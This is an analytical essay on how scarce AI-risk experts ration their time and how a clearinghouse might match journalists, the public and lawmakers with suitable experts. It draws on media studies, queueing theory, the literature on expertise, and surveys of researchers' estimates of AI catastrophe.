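A recording can reach any number of people, but an expert can hold only a limited number of conversations. Caruso could sing to the whole world on record, but if he taught singing, he could take only so many pupils. When a leading expert has time for one more conversation, one asker gets it, and the others have to choose between an expert who is almost as good and no one, and most of them should be glad of the former. But askers learn experts' names from broadcasts, where everyone can hear the best-known person at once, and then ask to talk to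 the same person in private.

When too many people want someone's time, a higher price would normally reduce demand. A popular singing teacher, for example, can raise the fee until there are only as many pupils as the teacher has time for. Experts on AI risk usually answer questions for free, so a famous expert costs no more to ask than an unknown one and has to ration time in some other way. If famous experts talk privately only to people who interest them, they probably favour askers who are already well known, or who know enough to ask an unusual question, over beginners with ordinary questions.

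Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, even if their success is out of proportion to the difference. Adler (2005) argues in *Stardom and Talent* that a star need not be more talented. People enjoy an artist more when they know something about the artist's work and can discuss it with friends, so they benefit from following whoever others follow, and early luck can make someone a star. An asker who settles for a less famous AI expert gets a slightly worse answer if Rosen's view holds for AI experts. If Adler is right, the answer may be just as good, but the asker loses the pleasure or usefulness of telling friends what Hinton said.

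### Who speaks in AI news

Researchers have counted who appears in news about AI, which is easier to observe than who receives requests. The newest of these studies, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, covers articles that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, contrary to the common complaint that companies dominate the coverage. But the speakers more often had practical experience of developing AI than scientific knowledge of how it works, and Lüders and colleagues concluded that independent assessments of the technology were scarce. The study compared groups of speakers, so it does not show how much a few individuals dominated.

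Journalists also treat different kinds of expert differently. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that when the *New York Times* quoted "experts" on what a particular technology could do, they typically worked in the commercial technology industry. Academics and people from non-profits appeared less often, and the newspaper usually presented them as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they were claiming.

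A Canadian study gives a clearer sign that journalists rely on a few experts. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, published in The Conversation in April 2023, reports the study's finding that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 news articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, were named more often than Bengio, Hinton and two other Canadians. Journalists were therefore already relying on Hinton before he resigned to warn about AI.

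The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* has the most detailed figures, which are also the oldest. Researchers at Oxford used the academic search engine Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in the United Kingdom and the 150 most-cited in the United States. They then searched for those names in articles published up to September 2019 by 34 British and 80 American news outlets.

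| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of news mentions that went to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70% |
| Share of academic citations that went to the same ten | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with no news mentions | 61.7% | 56% |
| Share of news mentions that went to scholars with industry ties | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of academic citations that went to scholars with industry ties | 15% | 19.3% |

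Across both countries, twelve people, two of them philosophers, accounted for 64% of all the mentions. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them. This gives Adler little support, because everyone in the sample was among the most cited people in the field, so the comparison cannot show whether journalists prefer eminent researchers to obscure ones. Citations also measure research, while journalists may be looking for people who explain things well.

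Technology journalists gave the Reuters Institute some less flattering reasons. Reporters are short of time, and a new source may not say anything they can use. One said that broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with them for too long. Some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles, so one interview can put a scholar in several newspapers. Industry ties were the strongest predictor of news mentions, perhaps because companies have large press offices or because they hire academics who are already famous.

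Because of the copied quotes, a count of mentions overstates how much time an expert spends on interviews. It also leaves out the requests that experts refuse. The figures don't show how many of the scholars with no mentions would have agreed to an interview if asked, but more than half of each country's leading academics had no mentions, and it would be surprising if none of them had time to spare. The data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and nobody appears to have repeated the count for people who speak about AI risk.

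### How long the wait gets

An expert who can keep up with requests on average will still keep people waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait in a simple case:

W = ρ/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the average number of requests that arrive each week, and μ is the average number the expert can answer in a week. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the share of the available hours that the expert is busy, and W is the average wait, in weeks, before the expert gets to a new request. The formula holds because, on average, a new request has ρ/(1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including any the expert is already answering, and each takes 1/μ weeks.

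For an expert who can answer five requests a week, the wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Requests a week (λ) | Share of hours busy (ρ) | Average wait (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 0.3 weeks |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 weeks |
| 4.75 | 95% | 3.8 weeks |
| 4.95 | 99% | 19.8 weeks |

Going from four requests a week to 4.75 makes the wait almost five times as long, because requests arrive irregularly and an expert with hardly any spare hours cannot catch up after a busy week. A member of the public might accept a wait of 0.8 weeks (nearly six days), but a journalist with a deadline the next morning could not.

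The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each one takes varies at random, that the expert answers them in the order they arrive, and that nobody gives up waiting. It applies only while requests arrive more slowly than the expert can answer them. With 1,200 requests a week and a capacity of five, Hinton's backlog would have grown by 1,195 every week. An expert in that position has to refuse nearly everyone, however generous they are with their time.

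Experts can answer people much sooner if they share one waiting list. Suppose ten experts each have their own list, can each answer five requests a week, and each receive 4.75, so that askers wait 3.8 weeks on average. If the experts merged their lists and each took the next request when free, the average wait would fall to about a third of a week. They would work the same hours, but none would sit idle while a colleague had a backlog. A clearinghouse could do this without recruiting more experts, as long as askers accepted whoever was free.

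### Passing hard questions up

Companies also have to stop their most knowledgeable people from spending the day on routine questions. Garicano (2000) showed mathematically in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it, a hierarchy based on knowledge is a natural solution. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists.

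For AI risk, the front line could be a set of written answers, such as those on AISafety.info, with good-enough experts above it and leading experts at the top. If the written answers settled 90% of the ten thousand requests, 1,000 would go on to the good-enough experts. If these experts settled 900, the other 100 would reach the leading experts. At an hour per request, ten leading experts would each spend ten hours. Two hundred good-enough experts would each spend five hours, including time on the 100 requests they could not settle.

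A short formula shows how many people one leading expert could support in a year:

n = T/(h × (1 − F))

T is the hours the expert has, h is the hours each question takes, and F is the share of questions that others settle first. With 240 hours, one hour per question and F at 99%, the expert could support 24,000 askers. At 95% the figure drops to 4,800, and at 90% to 2,400. The plan therefore depends heavily on the share of questions the lower levels can settle. The 90% and 9% are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real shares for questions about AI risk.

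Above all, the model depends on someone recognising which questions are hard. In a factory this is often easy, because a worker can see that a machine still does not run after a failed repair. But a person who gets a poor answer about AI risk may not notice that it was poor. "How likely is AI to kill everyone?" looks like a question for the front line, because a web page could answer it with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A more careful answer would explain why the estimates vary so much and whether AI researchers are especially good at making them.

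If the front line mistook 30 of the 100 hard questions for easy ones, 30 people would get poor answers, but the clearinghouse would appear to be working better because the leading experts would receive 30 fewer requests. If the lower levels were too cautious and passed up just 5% of the 9,900 questions they could have settled, the leading experts would receive another 495, and their load would be almost six times as large.

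Some versions of the model also assume that people higher up know everything that people below them know. This is often false for AI risk. Hinton, for example, had no answer for Allyn on regulation. Lüders and colleagues distinguish between experts who can explain how AI systems work and those who can build them but may not be able to explain them, which is another reason the most accomplished person may be the wrong one to ask. Some questions should therefore go to a different kind of specialist rather than to someone higher up.

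Garicano's hierarchy is useful because it is hard to match questions with the people who can answer them. If the person who reads incoming questions at a clearinghouse could tell from a short message who should answer, the asker could skip the levels in between. The clearinghouse would then need good judgement from that reader more than it needed many levels of experts.

### When the asker wants the name

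A journalist who calls Hinton may care more about being able to quote him than about the answer. Lüders and colleagues cite work by the communication researcher Daniel Nölleke on what makes an expert attractive to the media. His work emphasizes qualities such as reliability, prominence and concise speech, and mentions expertise only briefly. A good-enough expert can learn to be reliable and concise, but can't become prominent on request.

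Hinton knows that his name matters. In the Nobel Prize's interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, given shortly after he learned that he had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he hoped the award would make people take the fears he voices more seriously. He expected his arguments to carry more weight, although the prize had not made them any stronger.

This is a good objection to the idea that a clearinghouse could spare leading experts most media requests. A journalist reporting on why Hinton left Google needs to talk to Hinton, but one reporting on how chatbots work needs only someone who understands them and can explain them before the deadline. The British journalists' complaints about time suggest that many would accept such a person if they could find one quickly. It is not clear what share of requests is of each kind.

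Audiences also lose out when a programme relies on one well-known expert. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often disputes claims about what AI can do, criticised the American television network CBS for a soft interview that gave no thought to how someone with a different view might respond. He went through the transcript and added the replies he would have given had he been in the room. Marcus disagrees with Hinton about a good deal and is hardly neutral, but viewers can benefit from hearing a second expert without taking his side. A clearinghouse could offer CBS someone to interview alongside Hinton, even if it could not offer a replacement for him.

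Members of the public who want a private explanation need a famous expert less than journalists do, since they do not have to persuade an editor. They may still reasonably want one, because people who cannot judge an answer have to judge the person giving it, and a Nobel Prize is easier to check than an unfamiliar researcher's understanding of AI risk.

### What an hour on air is worth

Vaniver assumes that leading experts are too busy to answer thousands of requests. One could reply that they should spend less time on other work. At this point in his career, Hinton may do more good by giving another interview than by writing another paper. If 100,000 people hear an interview, and each gains as much from it as a private asker gains from one minute of conversation, the interview does as much good as about 1,670 hours of private conversation, which would take almost seven years at 240 hours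 a year.

Few hours of research are likely to be as valuable as an hour Geoffrey Hinton spends on television, though the rare hour that leads to a way of controlling advanced AI could be worth far more. A younger researcher with a promising project loses more than Hinton does by spending a day in television studios, and an expert who explains things badly achieves less there.

Even if the reply is right, it favors broadcasting over private conversation. The more good experts can do in an hour on air, the more good they forgo by spending it with one asker. A lawmaker drafting a bill could be an exception, since one conversation might affect millions of people. Most of the ten thousand would not be exceptions, so Vaniver's premise still holds. The experts' habit of making podcasts for the many and talking privately to a few is a reasonable use of their time, but experts might do better to choose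 those few for what they can do with the answer rather than for how interesting they are.

Broadcasting presumably has diminishing returns too, since a tenth interview will reach many people who heard one of the first nine. An interview's value also depends partly on the journalist. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC in 2024 that he rated media reporting on the subject about two out of ten. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that research on AI news partly supports his low opinion, but notes that individual journalists do respected work.

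On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had been trying to describe a psychological difficulty, and had to explain it again at greater length on his own website, where he could choose his words. Many people who saw the headline probably never read that explanation.

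## Who knows enough to answer, and who picks the list

If leading experts can take only a few requests, other people have to take the rest. Vaniver's fourth premise is that tens of people, perhaps hundreds, are good enough, meaning they would give a better answer than the asker would otherwise get. This standard doesn't require a degree, job or publication, and the same person can meet it for one asker and not for another.

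### A neighbour, a broadcaster and a lawmaker

Suppose a nurse asks the computer science student next door whether AI could kill everyone. If she didn't ask him, she would ask ChatGPT or a colleague whose knowledge of the subject comes from *The Terminator*. The student needs to know the main arguments and that researchers disagree about them, and he should admit what he doesn't know. It is harder for him to add something useful than it was in early 2023, because ChatGPT can explain the arguments too. But he may notice that she is really worried about her son's choice of degree, and she can come back and ask him again if he gets something wrong.

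A local radio station would otherwise book a different guest or drop the item. Even a well-informed guest can mislead an audience, as happened on Washington State television. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey he cited asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Someone who thinks there is a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 6% chance that it takes control and leaves people alive would answer 10%. Scher works on the subject for a living and easily knows enough to answer the nurse's questions. Unlike his viewers, she could have asked him what the survey said.

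Without a referred expert, a state senator who has to vote on an AI bill tomorrow would rely on legislative staff, committee witnesses and company lobbyists. These people already know a good deal, so their answers are harder to improve on. A researcher who can explain neural networks but has not read the bill may give a worse answer than a lobbyist who has, even after the senator allows for the lobbyist's motives. If the answer is wrong, the result may affect everyone in the state until the legislature returns to the subject.

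So Vaniver's standard already rises when the asker has better alternatives. It does not rise with the size of the audience, since a guest who is better than the likely replacement for one listener is also better for 20,000. But with a larger audience it becomes more worthwhile to look for someone better still. The search is worth the trouble if

N × L × (e₁ − e₂) > c

Here N is the number of people the answer affects, and L is the harm from misleading one of them. The available expert gives a misleading answer with probability e₁, a better expert does so with a lower probability e₂, and c measures the effort and delay of getting the better one. If the probabilities are 20% and 10%, choosing the better expert reduces the expected number of people misled by 0.1 for the nurse and by 2,000 for a station with 20,000 listeners. For the senator, N could be millions, and L could be larger too. A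 clearinghouse that uses one threshold for all three will either turn away useful volunteers or send some of them to the legislature too soon.

### Contributing to a field and talking about it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time among practitioners, without necessarily doing the work themselves. Collins tested his own after studying gravitational-wave physicists for decades. He and a physicist answered questions about the field in writing, and nine other physicists tried to tell which of the two was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins.

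A clearinghouse mostly needs people who can talk about the field. The nurse does not need someone who can invent a new way to train a neural network, so the pool can include good science journalists, policy staff and people who run research programmes. The senator may need someone who contributes to a field directly, but by drafting technology law rather than by doing machine learning research.

Collins and Evans also separate interactional expertise from what people can learn by reading. Someone who has read all the papers may not know which ones researchers no longer take seriously. This is a particular problem for AI risk. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* because many of their ideas existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations. He found the field "more split on many important questions than someone outside the field may infer". Seven of the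 17 accepted, to some degree, the common story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, while two explicitly disagreed with it. A keen reader of online forums could easily present that story to a caller as the consensus.

Whether Vaniver's estimate of "hundreds" is right therefore depends on whether keen readers count. They probably should for the nurse's question, so his estimate may well be too low there. For the radio station, the estimate may be about right, but nobody seems to have counted the people who could both represent the field's disagreements fairly and explain them on air.

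### No licence and no settled discipline

Unlike doctors, experts on AI risk have no licence that someone could check. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of 93 experts on AI safety and ethics, accepted anyone who said they worked on relevant research, so that it could include independent researchers and people in AI governance who may not publish. It relied on participants' own descriptions of their work and, where applicable, their professional email addresses. This is reasonable for a survey, where one unsuitable participant hardly affects the average, but riskier for a clearinghouse, which might refer a journalist to that participant.

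The obvious alternative is to recruit people who build AI systems. They know how the systems work, but they may not be skilled at predicting how those systems will affect the world. The research project AI Impacts regularly asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the future of AI. In its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap, but the researchers who ran the survey do not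 know why it is so large.

Technical knowledge still helps with some questions. A machine-learning researcher can say much more than a forecaster about whether a company can read an AI system's intentions from its inner workings. But the chance that AI causes human extinction also depends on how companies compete, what governments do and how people respond, and no profession trains people to judge all of these.

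### When two experts disagree

In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who contradict each other. The layperson lacks the expertise to check who is right, so Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

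TVW reported Scher's warning that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong." It also reported the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. Most viewers could not check Scher's claim that nobody knows how to build such an AI safely. Goldman suggests that they could still observe how well each expert answers the other's objections. If LeCun had a good reply to every point and Scher did not, that would be some evidence for LeCun. But a novice can mistake quickness for knowledge, and TVW's article contains no exchange between the two men. A debate would have been more useful to viewers than two separate statements.

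Goldman shows that counting the experts on each side can mislead, because extra supporters add little if they only repeat someone else's opinion. Suppose a novice starts with even odds that the danger is serious, and each expert is right about such things 70% of the time. When one expert says that the danger is serious, the odds become 7 to 3. Each further expert who agrees after looking into the matter independently multiplies the odds by 7/3, so nine independent experts would bring them to about 2,000 to 1. If eight of the nine say whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 7 to 3.

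In September 2026, the news site Zeteo listed nine experts in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) whose warnings were similar to those of the researcher Jacob Coxon. Two days earlier, Coxon had announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. The nine warnings are stronger evidence than one would be, but weaker than nine independent opinions. Coxon's post prompted others to speak and probably did not give them their opinions, but people who share employers, friends and reading can share a mistake. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who worry about AI takeover as a small world, in which two of the most prominent are married to each other. Sceptics who learned their scepticism from one another can also share a mistake.

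Credentials can help a novice rule out someone who has never studied AI, but they are little help in choosing among the field's top researchers. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance of catastrophe as less than 0.01% for LeCun, 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio.

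Almost every expert has interests that give a novice reason to discount what they say. LeCun long worked for a company that builds AI, and Scher's institute exists to warn about it. Employees who say that their own company's product might kill everyone seem to be speaking against their interests. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*. A sceptic could answer that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, although Coxon insisted that they were not a marketing stunt. Some critics add that fear of extinction could lead to rules that favour large companies over small competitors.

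Goldman puts most hope in track records. A novice may not understand how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but can go outside and see whether it happens. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because nobody will be left to check them if it happens, and ten safe years are only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose a novice trusts Hubinger and a sceptic equally, and takes their estimates of the risk of extinction this decade to be 10% and 1%. If the decade passes safely, the novice should raise their trust in the sceptic only from 50% to about 52%, because both thought survival was much more likely than extinction.

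Forecasts of smaller events are easier to check. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI and later scores them. The scores could show who understands the pace of progress. They would be weaker evidence of who is right about extinction, since someone can predict next year's AI systems correctly and still be wrong about whether people will control them. For example, Yudkowsky was surprised by how long AI stayed near the human level. That is evidence against his sense of timing, but much weaker evidence against his view of what happens once AI is far above that level.

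In this dispute, Goldman's tests make it easier to rule out bad experts than to choose between good ones. A clearinghouse can apply some of these tests for the asker by checking experts' credentials and asking about conflicts of interest before the call. But by choosing the expert, it also decides which side many askers will hear.

### What AI researchers believe about extreme risk

Judging whether a list of experts is lopsided requires knowing what the field believes. The largest recent source of evidence is the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which the project published in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited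 by mistake.

The median answer to the question Scher cited, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Kestin and Soares report that in the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question in the newer survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

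The low response rate matters if worried researchers were keener to reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 survey, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through an example. If people who put the risk at 10% or more had been three times as likely to respond, their true share would have been about 20% rather than the 40% the survey found. The general formula is

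p = s/(k − (k − 1)s)

where s is the share among respondents, k is how many times as likely the worried were to respond, and p is the true share. With k at 3, the 51% in the newer survey would fall to 26%. Christiano was testing how much such a bias could matter, and nobody knows the real value of k. It could also be less than 1, if researchers who fear for their jobs at AI companies avoid such surveys. The survey's authors think that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

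The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the extinction question was framed, and reports critics' complaint that speculative scenarios distract from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible, because a researcher can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about something else. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate how robust the method is because they misunderstand it.

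Three other recent surveys used different definitions. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises one by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes one by the technology site Cybernews. The figure from the third, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

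| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Chance that AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050 | Some low, some 60–80%, some unwilling to estimate |
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | Could a self-improving AI plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |
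| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 270 AI experts | Chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

The MIT figure happens to match the AI Impacts median, but it refers to a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than human extinction. A good-enough expert who quotes either number has to say which outcome it refers to.

### Ten names under three rules

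Suppose a clearinghouse wants ten experts for journalists who ask how likely an AI catastrophe is. It could choose people who work on the risk, a sample that matches the field, or equal numbers from each side.

People who work on the risk have read most about it and are easiest to find. Here are ten who study it or have warned about it, with estimates from *The AI Risk Spectrum* and, for Irving and Hubinger, Nautilus:

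| Name | Role | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer and researcher | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Former grantmaker | 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Former chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist | 20% |
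| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment, Anthropic | Over 10% |

The median is 48%. These people were estimating different things. Some meant extinction, others meant any permanent catastrophe, and Hubinger spoke only of the next decade. They are also leading experts, and less famous people who do the same work may hold less striking views. Even so, a journalist who called any of them would hear an estimate of at least 10%, and one who called them all might report that experts consider catastrophe about as likely as not.

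The clearinghouse could use the AI Impacts results to choose ten experts whose views match the field. Five would then put the risk at 10% or more, including two or three at 25% or more. The other five would put it below 10%, including two or three at 1% or less. A journalist who called all ten would get a fair picture, but most journalists call one or two. If they called two at random, there is a 44% chance that both would be on the same side of the 10% line. Many individual articles would therefore be unbalanced, even though the clearinghouse would be balanced over a large number of them.

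Offering one speaker per side solves that problem, since the journalist always hears a disagreement. But if the clearinghouse picks each side's clearest advocates, it may offer five people like Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of doom at over 95%, and five like LeCun, who puts it at under 0.01%. The audience would hear that experts expect either near-certain doom or almost no danger, although about half of the surveyed researchers gave answers from 1% to 25%. Nobody would speak for the Nordic researchers who said that too little is known to make an estimate. Pairing also puts LeCun on the unworried side, although he told TVW that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger because it will shape the information people get.

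Matching the field looks fairest, but the result depends on who counts as part of the field. If it includes everyone who publishes at AI conferences, most of the ten may never have studied the risk, whereas limiting it to people who study the risk gives a result close to the table above. The choice depends mainly on why people who work on AI risk are more worried than other AI researchers. Their estimates deserve extra weight if studying the subject made them worried, but not if they chose it because they were already worried. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the surveys cannot separate them because they do not follow the same people from before they entered the field.

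A clearinghouse could avoid depending on a single rule by choosing experts for their knowledge of the question and telling the journalist where each one stands. It could write one line, such as "She estimates the risk at 50%; the median in the largest recent survey was 10%." This would help most when the journalist has time for only one call.

The spread of estimates may matter less to the senator. A reader of Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for similar policies, since both are far too high. Another pointed out that some experts may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI. A senator who voted against regulation because of such an estimate would undermine the assumption behind it.

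### Objections to a list of experts

Critics can object that people who volunteer to talk to strangers about human extinction probably feel strongly about it. If the 26% of surveyed researchers who put the risk at 25% or more were five times as likely to volunteer as their colleagues, they would make up 64% of the volunteers. Before the talk, the audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave an average estimate of 50.5%, which shows how far people who seek out this subject can differ from researchers. McLean acknowledges a similar bias in his interviews, since everyone he approached was at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk.

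Another objection is that many questions about AI are not technical. In *Experts alone can't handle AI*, Scheufele, Brossard and Newman, three communication researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argue that technology leaders can say what AI might do, but that deciding what to use it for is a matter of values, ethics and fairness. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the safety of moving genes between organisms with hardly any public involvement. They think a wider group would also have discussed cost and access, and might have helped prevent today's unaffordable gene therapies for sickle cell disease. That is speculative, but they are right that experts can answer every question on the agenda correctly and still leave out questions other people care about.

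Members of the public sometimes know things that the experts do not. Collins and Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the land. Government scientists expected the contamination to pass quickly, partly because they misjudged how caesium behaves in the local soil. They also gave grazing advice that the farmers knew was impractical. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they had contributory expertise in keeping sheep on those hills. A teacher who watches pupils use chatbots every day may likewise know more about the effects on homework than an AI researcher does. This supports putting teachers on the roster for questions about schools. The argument is weaker for questions about extinction, which nobody has experienced.

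Scheufele and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 64.6% of Americans wanted the public to have a say in how society applies science and technology. A clearinghouse could help people take part more effectively by improving their understanding of the subject. But if it only passes answers from experts to askers, the experts will not learn what the public knows. It could at least publish the questions it receives, so researchers and politicians can see what people want to know.

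Some science media centres, which put journalists in touch with scientists, address the worry about who picks the list by publishing their selection rules. Under its *Expert selection policy*, New Zealand's Science Media Centre chooses experts based on relevant peer-reviewed publications, professional experience, current work in the field, and availability before the journalist's deadline. It does not select experts for their stance on an issue or prefer spokespeople to specialists. It also refuses unsolicited comments, which keeps out people who come forward because they feel strongly. Experts must declare possible conflicts of interest, and the centre publishes these declarations with their comments.

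The centre also chooses AI experts from outside computer science. In September 2026, it asked several experts whether the world should slow AI down. Scoop reported that Cassandra Mudgway, a legal scholar, said the question was ultimately about responsibility. She wanted to know what the law should require of companies when they can foresee harm.

These rules would need some changes for AI risk. Peer-reviewed publications are a poor test of expertise here because much of the discussion happens on forums and inside companies. Requiring them would also exclude many of the governance practitioners whom *Studying People to Study AI* deliberately included. Ignoring stance does not guarantee a balanced list, because the balance depends on who meets the other criteria. Financial declarations also leave out an expert's convictions. An asker would want to know if a researcher with no shares in any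 AI company had spent ten years arguing that AI will kill everyone.

Somebody also has to enforce the rules. At the New Zealand centre, an advisory group makes the final decision when someone questions an expert's suitability. Under Science Media Centre's *SMC Advisory Group Terms of Reference Updated 2022* (2022), the group also resolves formal complaints and can appoint up to three members to advise on balance and expert selection. Still, people who dislike the experts' answers will dispute the selection. In *New Zealand Science Media Centre exposed for censorship* (2013), GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, accused the centre of using scientific opinion selectively after it published harsh comments on a paper about the crops' risks. Because the centre had published its terms of reference, GMWatch could accuse it of breaking them, and readers could check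 the accusation against the rules.

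## Services that match journalists with scientists

In the summer of 2018, a sports reporter in the American Midwest was finishing a story about a high-school football player with clinical depression. The reporter had quotes from coaches but none from an expert on teenage depression, so the reporter emailed SciLine, a free service at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that connects journalists with scientists. Within two hours, SciLine had found a clinical psychologist in North Carolina, who was quoted in the story. SciLine described the case in Nieman Reports, in an account of its first year.

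Vaniver's fifth premise is that people with questions and people with answers cannot easily find each other. Reporters had trouble finding scientists long before the public began to ask about AI risk, and several organisations have tried to solve this problem. Their records are probably the best evidence on whether a clearinghouse can work, although they cover journalists' questions far better than anyone else's.

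### From request to introduction

A clearinghouse handles a request in about six steps. SciLine's process is described in its first-year account and in *How many good science sources does your newsroom have?*, a Cronkite News Lab article for television newsrooms.

1. At intake, the reporter describes the story, the expert it needs and the deadline. SciLine promises to get back to the reporter within 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern Time.
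2. Staff check whether the request is in scope. SciLine serves professional journalists who need scientific evidence or someone to explain it.
3. Staff with master's degrees or doctorates search a database for someone who knows the exact subject. If the database has nobody suitable, they search the web.
4. They vet the candidate's published research and current projects. They also watch clips of lectures to judge whether the person would suit television, radio or print.
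5. Before making the introduction, they ask the scientist whether they are free and willing to talk before the deadline. Only then does the reporter get the scientist's contact details.
6. They follow up by finding out whether the story quoted the scientist and what both sides thought of the service.

A reporter who uses a directory of experts has to guess which person fits the story, check their background and hope that they answer before the deadline. Broadcast Interview Source, an American company, has published a directory since 1984, first as the *Talk Show Guest Directory* and now as a yearbook of experts. The British company ResponseSource has a page called *AI experts available to provide comment to journalists*.

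A reporter can instead put out an open call for sources, which is a published or emailed description of the expert they want. This saves them from searching, but anyone who sees the call can reply, and the reporter has to vet everyone who does. For the story about the football player, an open call might have brought replies from thirty therapists who wanted to promote their books, while the psychologists listed in a directory might have been on holiday.

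### What a matching market needs

Alvin Roth shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for his work on matching, and helped design the systems that assign new American doctors to hospitals and kidneys to patients. His paper *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* (2008) describes three things a market needs to work well.

A matching market has to be thick, meaning that enough people on both sides take part at the same time. For example, some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate one but incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. A hospital with only two pairs will rarely find a swap, while a national pool with hundreds of pairs will find many.

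A market with many participants can become congested, meaning that people run out of time before they have considered enough possible matches. Roth studied how American clinical psychologists used to get internships. The training programmes made offers by telephone on a single day, and each had to wait for one candidate's reply before offering the place to the next. Many programmes could not get through their lists in time.

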